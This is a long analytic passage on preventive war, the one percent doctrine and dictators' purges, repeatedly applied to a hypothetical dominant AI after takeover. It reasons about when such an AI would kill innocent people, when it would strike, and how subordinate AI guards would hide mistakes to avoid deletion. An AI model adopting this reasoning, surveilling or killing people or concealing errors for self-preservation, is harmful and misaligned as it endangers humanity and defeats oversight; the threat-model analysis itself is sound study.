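The United States had a very strong motive for preventive war between 1945 and 1949, when it had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any untrusted power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" *Life* magazine printed the remark in 1957, just after he died.

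The philosopher Bertrand Russell's position is less clear. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and to fight only if it refused to accept international control of atomic energy. Nigel Lawson, who heard Russell speak as a schoolboy in 1948 and later became a British finance minister, remembered him arguing plainly for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, an editor of Russell's letters, replied that Russell had made war conditional on the Soviet Union continuing its aggressive policy. Lawson answered that Russell expected it to continue. If Lawson was right about that, the condition makes little practical difference, because Russell would have expected his threat to lead to war.

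Historians disagree about why the United States held back. One reason was that it might not have won. Silverstone reports that the country had no bombs ready for immediate use in April 1947, and only 13 that July. In 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the defence secretary and the head of the air force urged President Truman to consider a plan that called for as many as 100 bombs, or more. The United States had 50, and 32 bombers to carry them, too few to be sure of stopping the Soviet army from striking back in Europe. Time's *Background For War* made a similar argument in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. If American bombs ruined Soviet cities, Communist leaders could move into the great cities of Western Europe, and the Americans would have to bomb their own allies, invade, or give up the continent.

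Leaders also objected on moral grounds. NSC-68, the 1950 document that set out American strategy for the Cold War, predicted that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators". The commandant of the Air War College lost his job after telling a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans rejected attacking the Soviet Union while the United States was still ahead, and 13% were in favour. Yet in another poll that year, 64% thought a major war was bound to come.

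It is hard to say how much the moral objections mattered. Silverstone argues that they were never really tested before 1949, because the United States couldn't have carried out the attack anyway. But Truman never ordered a crash programme to build the forces the attack would have needed. President Eisenhower later had a much larger arsenal. He raised preventive war several times in 1953 and 1954, and suggested that a duty to future generations might require it. He rejected it mainly because Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans and because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the world after such a victory.

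The surviving record may also make leaders look more restrained than they were. Gentile notes that American leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars realised, although two of the three reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable thought he overstated this.

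The United States tolerated a far greater danger than a one-in-a-million threat. The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. The two countries never fought a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so the people who called war inevitable were wrong. That doesn't prove that waiting was the safer choice, since the world may have been lucky.

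### Osirak

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, on 7 June 1981, is probably the most famous preventive strike on a nuclear programme. Iraq said the reactor was for scientific research. Israel believed it was part of a secret weapons programme, and wanted to destroy it before it started running, because bombing it after that could have caused a meltdown. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges that the raid succeeded by Israel's own standard, because it destroyed the reactor. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, quotes a stronger claim, that the raid ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever, and contrasts it with the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls this the "Osiraq myth".

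Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 support Reiter. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded from them that the attack triggered a new covert weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* takes this to mean that the strike was counterproductive. Braut-Hegghammer herself judged its effects mixed, though she thought such attacks could raise the long-term risk.

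Defenders can reply that the delay was very valuable. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 without a nuclear weapon, and the war and inspections that followed ended its programme. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making the job much easier. Defenders can also point to the reactor that Israel bombed in Syria in 2007, which Syria isn't known to have replaced.

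There are too few cases to settle the argument. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the times when states have bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that air strikes don't always produce the desired results. They may halt a programme temporarily, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

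### Iraq in 2003

The United States went to war with Iraq again in 2003, this time to remove its government. In October 2002, President George W. Bush acknowledged that he didn't know how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, but said there was "every reason to assume the worst". Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that the country couldn't wait for proof. In Congress, 77% of senators and 69% of representatives voted to authorise force.

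Americans disliked preventive war in principle but often accepted it in particular cases. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports that 76% of those surveyed in November 2003 agreed that the United States shouldn't attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when the questions described specific threats. An AI trained to follow a general rule against preventive attacks might similarly make exceptions when considering a particular group of people.

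American-led investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that violence in the Iraq war and its aftermath had directly killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people, most of them civilians. It put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including future care for veterans. The occupation also led to a new al-Qaeda branch in Iraq, which grew into Islamic State and by 2014 controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria.

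The war's defenders point out that Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and that the investigators thought he meant to resume making weapons once sanctions ended. The invasion permanently prevented that. Libya also gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, and some supporters credit the invasion. These are real benefits, but they have to be weighed against hundreds of thousands of deaths.

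### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he was rolling back a threat to his country's survival. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Six months earlier, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) had cited Osirak as a warning about the risk of miscalculation.

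The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), gives Iran's alleged nuclear programme as the reason. It also reports that in July the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, believed Iran's enriched uranium was still at its nuclear facilities.

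Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify its current stockpile of enriched uranium. The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day the bombing began in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from 13 November. At that time, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the agency didn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Less than a week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm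 as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

Supporters of the attacks can fairly say that Iran lost most of the machinery it would need to enrich uranium for a bomb, and that inspections alone had not stopped it from building up its stockpile. But the attacks also left other countries knowing much less about what remained. An AI could face the same problem if war wrecked the systems it used to watch people. Suppose its guards would normally catch 99% of secret attempts to build a rival, but only 50% after a failed attack. The share they missed would rise from 1% to 50%, so the attack would have to cut the number of attempts by more than 98% to make the AI safer.

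### Where the one percent doctrine came from

The journalist Ron Suskind described an extreme form of preventive reasoning in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, intelligence officials told Cheney, by then vice president, that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden. On Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the response mattered, not the analysis or the weight of the evidence.

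Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If it has a 1% chance of happening, preventing it is worth up to $10 billion to a risk-neutral government. If the government treats the attack as certain, it will pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. Treating a one-in-a-million threat as certain would exaggerate the danger a millionfold.

The mistake gets worse when there are many threats. Suppose there are a hundred unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of causing the same loss, and removing each one takes resources worth a tenth of that loss. Someone who treats each threat as certain will think every removal is worthwhile. But removing all hundred takes resources worth ten times the loss, while on average only one of the threats would have happened.

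The Iraq war shows how much the rule could justify. If the war had been meant to remove a 1% risk, the $1.8 trillion the United States spent would have made sense only if the disaster would have caused about $180 trillion of damage, more than the world economy produces in a year. Bush and his advisers thought the chance that Iraq had dangerous weapons was far higher than 1%, so bad intelligence may explain more of the decision than Cheney's rule does.

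### Risks created by the response

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised Cheney's rule in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), mainly because the response to a threat can carry risks of its own. A war that removes a 1% chance of disaster but has a 2% chance of causing an equally bad one doubles the danger. A government that treated every risk of at least 1% as certain would have to fight the war to prevent the first disaster and avoid it to prevent the second. In practice, leaders can escape this contradiction by applying the rule only to their enemies, which leads them to war.

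Sunstein has also written about *probability neglect*, the tendency to ignore how unlikely an outcome is when it arouses strong feelings. In an experiment he often cites, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart compared what Americans spent on security with what they gained. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimated that the country was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 11. They assumed that this extra spending prevented 45% of the losses that terrorism would otherwise cause. To be worthwhile, it would then have to be set against

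$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667

attacks a year that would each do $100 million of damage, or more than four a day. They put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million.

### The best case for Cheney's rule

The same arithmetic gives a different answer for a nuclear attack. If an attack would do $5 trillion of damage, the extra security would be worthwhile as long as such an attack would otherwise happen about once every 30 years. If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, a 1% chance of that happening means 5,000 deaths on average, more than the September 11 attacks caused. A government can therefore have good reason to act forcefully on a 1% threat without pretending it is certain.

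Cheney's rule also makes more sense for some responses than for others. A government either investigates the Pakistani scientists or doesn't, and if there is a 1% chance that they are helping terrorists build a nuclear bomb, it should investigate them as thoroughly as if it were sure. The head of the CIA flew to Pakistan to press its president about them. An investigation costs little, can stop at any time and is unlikely to cause a disaster of its own, none of which is true of a war. For a dominant AI, the same reasoning would support watching people closely but not killing them.

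Sunstein accepted part of this defence. He thought governments should take unlikely catastrophes seriously even when nobody can estimate their probability well, and should sometimes pay more than the average loss to prevent them, as people do when they buy insurance. But he also wanted governments to consider the costs and dangers of the response.

Some cautious AIs would follow Cheney's rule only in part. The CARA AI with $1 trillion would give up nearly all of it to remove a one-in-a-million threat, almost as if defeat were certain. But it wouldn't launch an attack that was more likely to destroy it than the threat was.

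### How far the comparison extends to an AI

The leaders in these cases had poor information. Bush was wrong about Iraq's weapons, and the IAEA still can't find a plant that Iran told it about. An AI with several guards for every person would probably make fewer such mistakes, so it would have less reason to attack harmless people. It would also be more likely to succeed if it attacked, and its success would last longer if it killed everyone, whereas the strike on Osirak left Iraq's scientists alive to try again.

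Elected leaders also don't stay in office for long. Levy points out that they suffer the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the harm from delay to their successors, which gives them a reason to put war off. An AI that expected to rule for a million years would face both, and models of patience and war suggest that it might find a war worthwhile that no president would. But short terms can make leaders hurry. In August 2002, Cheney said the administration wouldn't leave Iraq for a later one to resolve. An AI that expected to stay in power, and whose lead was growing, would have no such deadline.

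Levy adds that people tend to take more risks when they face losses, and that leaders often gamble to keep the positions they have. He gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example. An AI might not share this tendency, although one that had learned from human behaviour could have picked it up.

Allies and voters did a lot to restrain the United States. It could have lost Western Europe in a war with the Soviet Union, and most Americans opposed striking first. A dominant AI would have no allies to lose or voters to persuade, much as it could lack the restraints on human powers that Bostrom listed. The remaining restraint is the moral objection to striking first. NSC-68 and Truman show that powerful people can take this objection seriously even when they are frightened, but it would restrain an AI only if the AI had something like it among its goals.

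The United States of the late 1940s also wasn't nearly as strong as a dominant AI would be. Thirteen bombs couldn't guarantee victory over the Soviet Union, so American restraint is weak evidence of how a power would behave if it were sure of winning. It may be a better guide to the first years after an AI takes the lead, when the AI is stronger than anyone else but people could still do it serious damage.

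## Political purges as attempts to remove every possible rival

Preventive wars deal with rivals abroad, but most rulers have more to fear from the people around them. Dictators lose power to coups more often than in any other way. Many respond with *purges*, in which they dismiss, imprison or kill members of the government, the army or the ruling party. A ruler who wants no rivals, but can't tell loyal followers from disloyal ones, has to remove both.

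### The Great Terror

Soviet secret police records show 1,118 executions in 1936, 353,074 in 1937, 328,618 in 1938 and 2,552 in 1939. The total for 1937 and 1938, the worst years of Joseph Stalin's Great Terror, is 681,692. That is about 930 a day, or roughly one in every 240 Soviet citizens. Estimates that include deaths in the camps go as high as 1.2 million.

Stalin and his closest aides personally approved about 44,000 of the sentences. Most of the other victims died in mass operations, in which the secret police (the NKVD) targeted whole categories of people. An order of July 1937 against former rich peasants, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements" limited how many people each region could execute. The limits initially totaled about 76,000, but Moscow kept raising them, and the police eventually shot about 387,000 people under the order. Similar operations against Poles, Germans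 and other groups with ties abroad killed about 247,000 of the roughly 345,000 people sentenced.

Moscow judged the police on whether they fulfilled these limits, much as it judged factory managers on their production targets, according to VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*. An officer who found few enemies therefore seemed to be failing. Interrogators also tortured prisoners into naming accomplices, and these forced accusations became the evidence for the next wave of arrests. When the leadership stopped the mass operations in November 1938, it blamed their excesses on enemies who had infiltrated the NKVD.

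### Killing innocent people knowingly

In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) argue that a dictator with poor information about his enemies can have a rational motive to kill people he knows are probably harmless. They compared their model with archive data on Stalin's three major campaigns of repression.

The dictator has to choose how much evidence to require. If he requires a lot, he spares some real enemies, and if he requires little, he kills many innocent people. Suppose a suspect has a probability p of being an enemy. Sparing an enemy costs the ruler L, and killing an innocent person costs him c. He does better by killing the suspect when pL > (1 − p)c, or

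**p > c/(c + L).**

Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the NKVD during the Terror, reportedly told his officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away. If sparing a spy is ten times as bad as killing an innocent person, the police should kill anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being a spy. If it is a million times as bad, a one-in-a-million chance is enough. A dominant AI that placed no value on people and didn't need them would lose almost nothing by killing an innocent person, so its threshold would be close to zero.

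An earlier version of the model, in Gregory, Schröder and Sonin's *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), assumes that democratic politicians adapt to the voters, while a dictator can change who the citizens are. For example, suppose a ruler falls if at least half the population opposes him, and 51 people out of 100 do. If he knows who they are, he can save himself by killing three of them. If his police classify people correctly only 60% of the time, he has to kill about ten suspects, about four of them loyal. At 55% accuracy, he has to kill about 17, including seven or eight who are loyal. At 50%, the police are only guessing, and no number of killings helps, because loyal and disloyal people are killed in proportion to their numbers.

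So worse information leads to more innocent deaths until it becomes so bad that killing is pointless. How many enemies a ruler believes he has and how secure he is also matter. If 55 of the 100 people opposed him, he would need to kill 11 even with perfect information.

Three campaigns by one dictator are a weak test of a general theory. A paranoid ruler who thought nearly all his victims were guilty might have left similar records. But leaders who set the number of executions before the police had chosen the victims must have expected many mistakes.

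### What the purge did to the Red Army

Stalin also purged his officers. He had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals killed, and the purge removed most of the generals just below them. Two years later, the Red Army lost about 127,000 men in its invasion of Finland, nearly five times as many as Finland did. In 1941, Germany captured about three million Soviet soldiers in six months.

Some historians think the purge explains less of this than it seems to. Roger Reese, a historian of the Red Army, used Soviet archives to show that the army discharged about 7.7% of its officers in 1937 and 3.7% in 1938, and that about 30% of those it purged later came back. Western writers had once believed that the purge removed between a quarter and a half of all officers. Reese puts more weight on the army's rapid growth, which would have left it short of trained officers even without the purge. The Red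 Army also won a major battle against Japan in 1939, and France collapsed within six weeks in 1940 although it had not purged its officers.

But percentages of the whole officer corps understate the damage, because the purge fell most heavily on the people who planned and commanded large operations. It may also have changed how the survivors behaved. Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov studied millions of Soviet personnel records from the Second World War and found that soldiers from places where Stalin's repression had been harsher were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to desert, but won fewer medals for personal bravery. Fear seems to have made them more obedient and less willing to take the initiative.

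### Rulers purge when it is safe

The political scientist Jun Sudduth found in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to carry out a coup. In a dissertation covering 438 dictators, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Sudduth argues that this often happens just after a coup, whether it succeeded or failed, because the elite then finds it harder to organise another.

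Suppose a group of generals has a 5% chance of eventually overthrowing the ruler, but would have a 10% chance if he tried to purge them now. He is safer leaving them alone. Now suppose a failed coup scatters their supporters, and their chance of overthrowing him during a purge falls to 1%. If he expects them to recover fully in a few years, he is safer purging them at once.

Strength can therefore make a ruler less tolerant, because it removes the danger of provoking his rivals. This is compatible with the argument that a secure AI has little to gain from killing people, because the ruler in the example is strong only for the moment. If he expected the generals to stay weak forever, they would hardly threaten him, and he would gain little by removing them. By this reasoning, a dominant AI that expected people to recover, and couldn't be sure of containing them when they did, would be most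 likely to attack just after taking power, while they were disorganised.

Purges seem to help rulers stay in power. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that a military purge within the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely. Other political scientists have found that purges raise the risk of coups by shrinking the ruler's base of support. The two findings are hard to compare because rulers choose when to purge. If they mostly purge when they are already strong, some of their later safety comes from that strength.

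How a ruler purges rivals also matters. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* warns that purged rivals who avoid prison may come back to trouble the ruler. It also discusses Mohammed bin Nayef, a former Saudi crown prince whom the government arrested in 2020 and charged with treason. Executing him would remove him permanently but could turn the rest of the royal family against his replacement, Mohammed bin Salman. In this report's terms, the Saudi government has contained bin Nayef and has so far avoided the backlash that eliminating him might cause.

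### China's generals

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed senior officers on a scale that even specialists did not expect. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or might have been purged. These two groups included 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals during that time.

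The most senior was Zhang Youxia, second only to Xi on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China announced an investigation of him in January 2026, and in September the party leadership expelled him and another commission member, Liu Zhenli. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official findings that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes. In October, the party's Central Committee met with 279 of its 376 members and alternates present and expelled 33 former senior officials, according to Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the commission, which once had seven members, now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general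 who helps oversee military discipline.

Analysts have to infer much of the rest. Lin and colleagues counted officers as possibly purged if they missed important meetings. Absence isn't always a reliable sign, since Wang Qiang, who commanded one of China's five regional commands, went missing and later reappeared. In November 2026, observers identified new regional commanders from their insignia and where they sat at a conference, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

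Xi's motives are even less certain. Lin and colleagues list corruption, poor performance, doubts about loyalty and officers building their own networks of supporters as possible reasons. Some analysts who have studied the careers of the dismissed officers think Xi mainly wanted an army that was readier to fight. Sudduth points out that Zhang was experienced and respected, so leaving him in a powerful post for a long time was a risk even if he seemed loyal. If that was the reason, Xi removed him because he might later have become a threat, and a dominant AI would think the same way about people who might one day build a rival.

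The effects on the army are mixed so far. In 2024, China began large exercises around Taiwan within four days of events that angered it. In April 2025, it took 19 days, and the exercise was poorly organised. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. But China's military activity in the region increased overall in 2025, and Lin and colleagues found no significant disruption to normal operations, though a serious war would be a much harder test.

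Xi had chosen many of these officers himself. He promoted 35 people to full general or admiral from 2020 onwards, and investigators appear to have looked into 32 of them. Whether the officers were corrupt or Xi had grown suspicious of them, the same could happen with each replacement. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) announced that the party had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", and called the dangers it still faced protracted and serious. A ruler who needs generals can't permanently remove the threat they pose, because he has to keep appointing new ones.

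### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so a ruler who uses more repression knows less about how much support he has. Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma*. It helps explain why dictators often pay their supporters lavishly as well as frightening them. But if supporters take the money and praise the ruler whether or not they are loyal, he still can't tell which of them are.

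A purge can therefore make the next one bloodier. In the earlier example, fear might make loyal and disloyal people behave more alike, so that the police are right 55% of the time instead of 60%. The ruler would then have to kill about 17 people instead of about 10.

Fear can also keep advisers from warning a ruler about threats from outside. Ivan Proskurov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, contradicted Stalin about German intentions and lost his job in 1940. His successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on many reports that Germany was preparing to invade, but dismissed the most alarming ones as probable disinformation, as Stalin did. The invasion in June 1941 took much of the army by surprise. Stalin might have ignored a braver adviser too, but he had made it dangerous for advisers to insist.

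Some rulers stop purging when they need the truth. Sudduth describes how Saddam Hussein routinely dismissed competent officers until he realised that losing his war with Iran could cost him power. He then promoted officers on merit and encouraged his commanders to talk to each other, and the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. A dominant AI with no outside enemy would have less reason to correct itself in this way.

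### How far an AI resembles a frightened ruler

Dictators who lose power often end up dead, in prison or in exile, so they have an unusually strong motive to remove rivals. A dominant AI might have as much to lose, but it could be less likely to lose it all at once if copies with its goals were safe elsewhere.

Rulers also need the kinds of people they purge. Stalin needed officers, and Xi needs generals who can win a war. Once machines could do all the work, a dominant AI wouldn't need people. So the damage that purges do to armies and governments is a poor reason to expect such an AI to spare people, though it is a good reason to expect it to be cautious about purging any AIs it relies on.

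The AI might understand those other AIs far better than any dictator understands his generals. It could inspect their internal workings, or run them through thousands of simulated chances to betray it. It could also shut down a suspect and restore it later if the suspicion was wrong. That makes false alarms less harmful but also more likely, because a ruler who loses almost nothing by removing an innocent subordinate will act on very weak evidence.

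A subordinate AI that expected to be shut down on weak evidence would have the same reason to keep quiet as Stalin's advisers. Suppose one of the AIs guarding people notices that it almost missed a secret project. The dominant AI badly needs to know this, because the near miss might reveal a blind spot that all the guards share. A guard with exactly the same goals as the dominant AI will report the mistake even if it is deleted as a result, but a guard whose goals have drifted may hide the mistake to protect itself. The dominant AI will therefore get the least information from the guards that worry it most.
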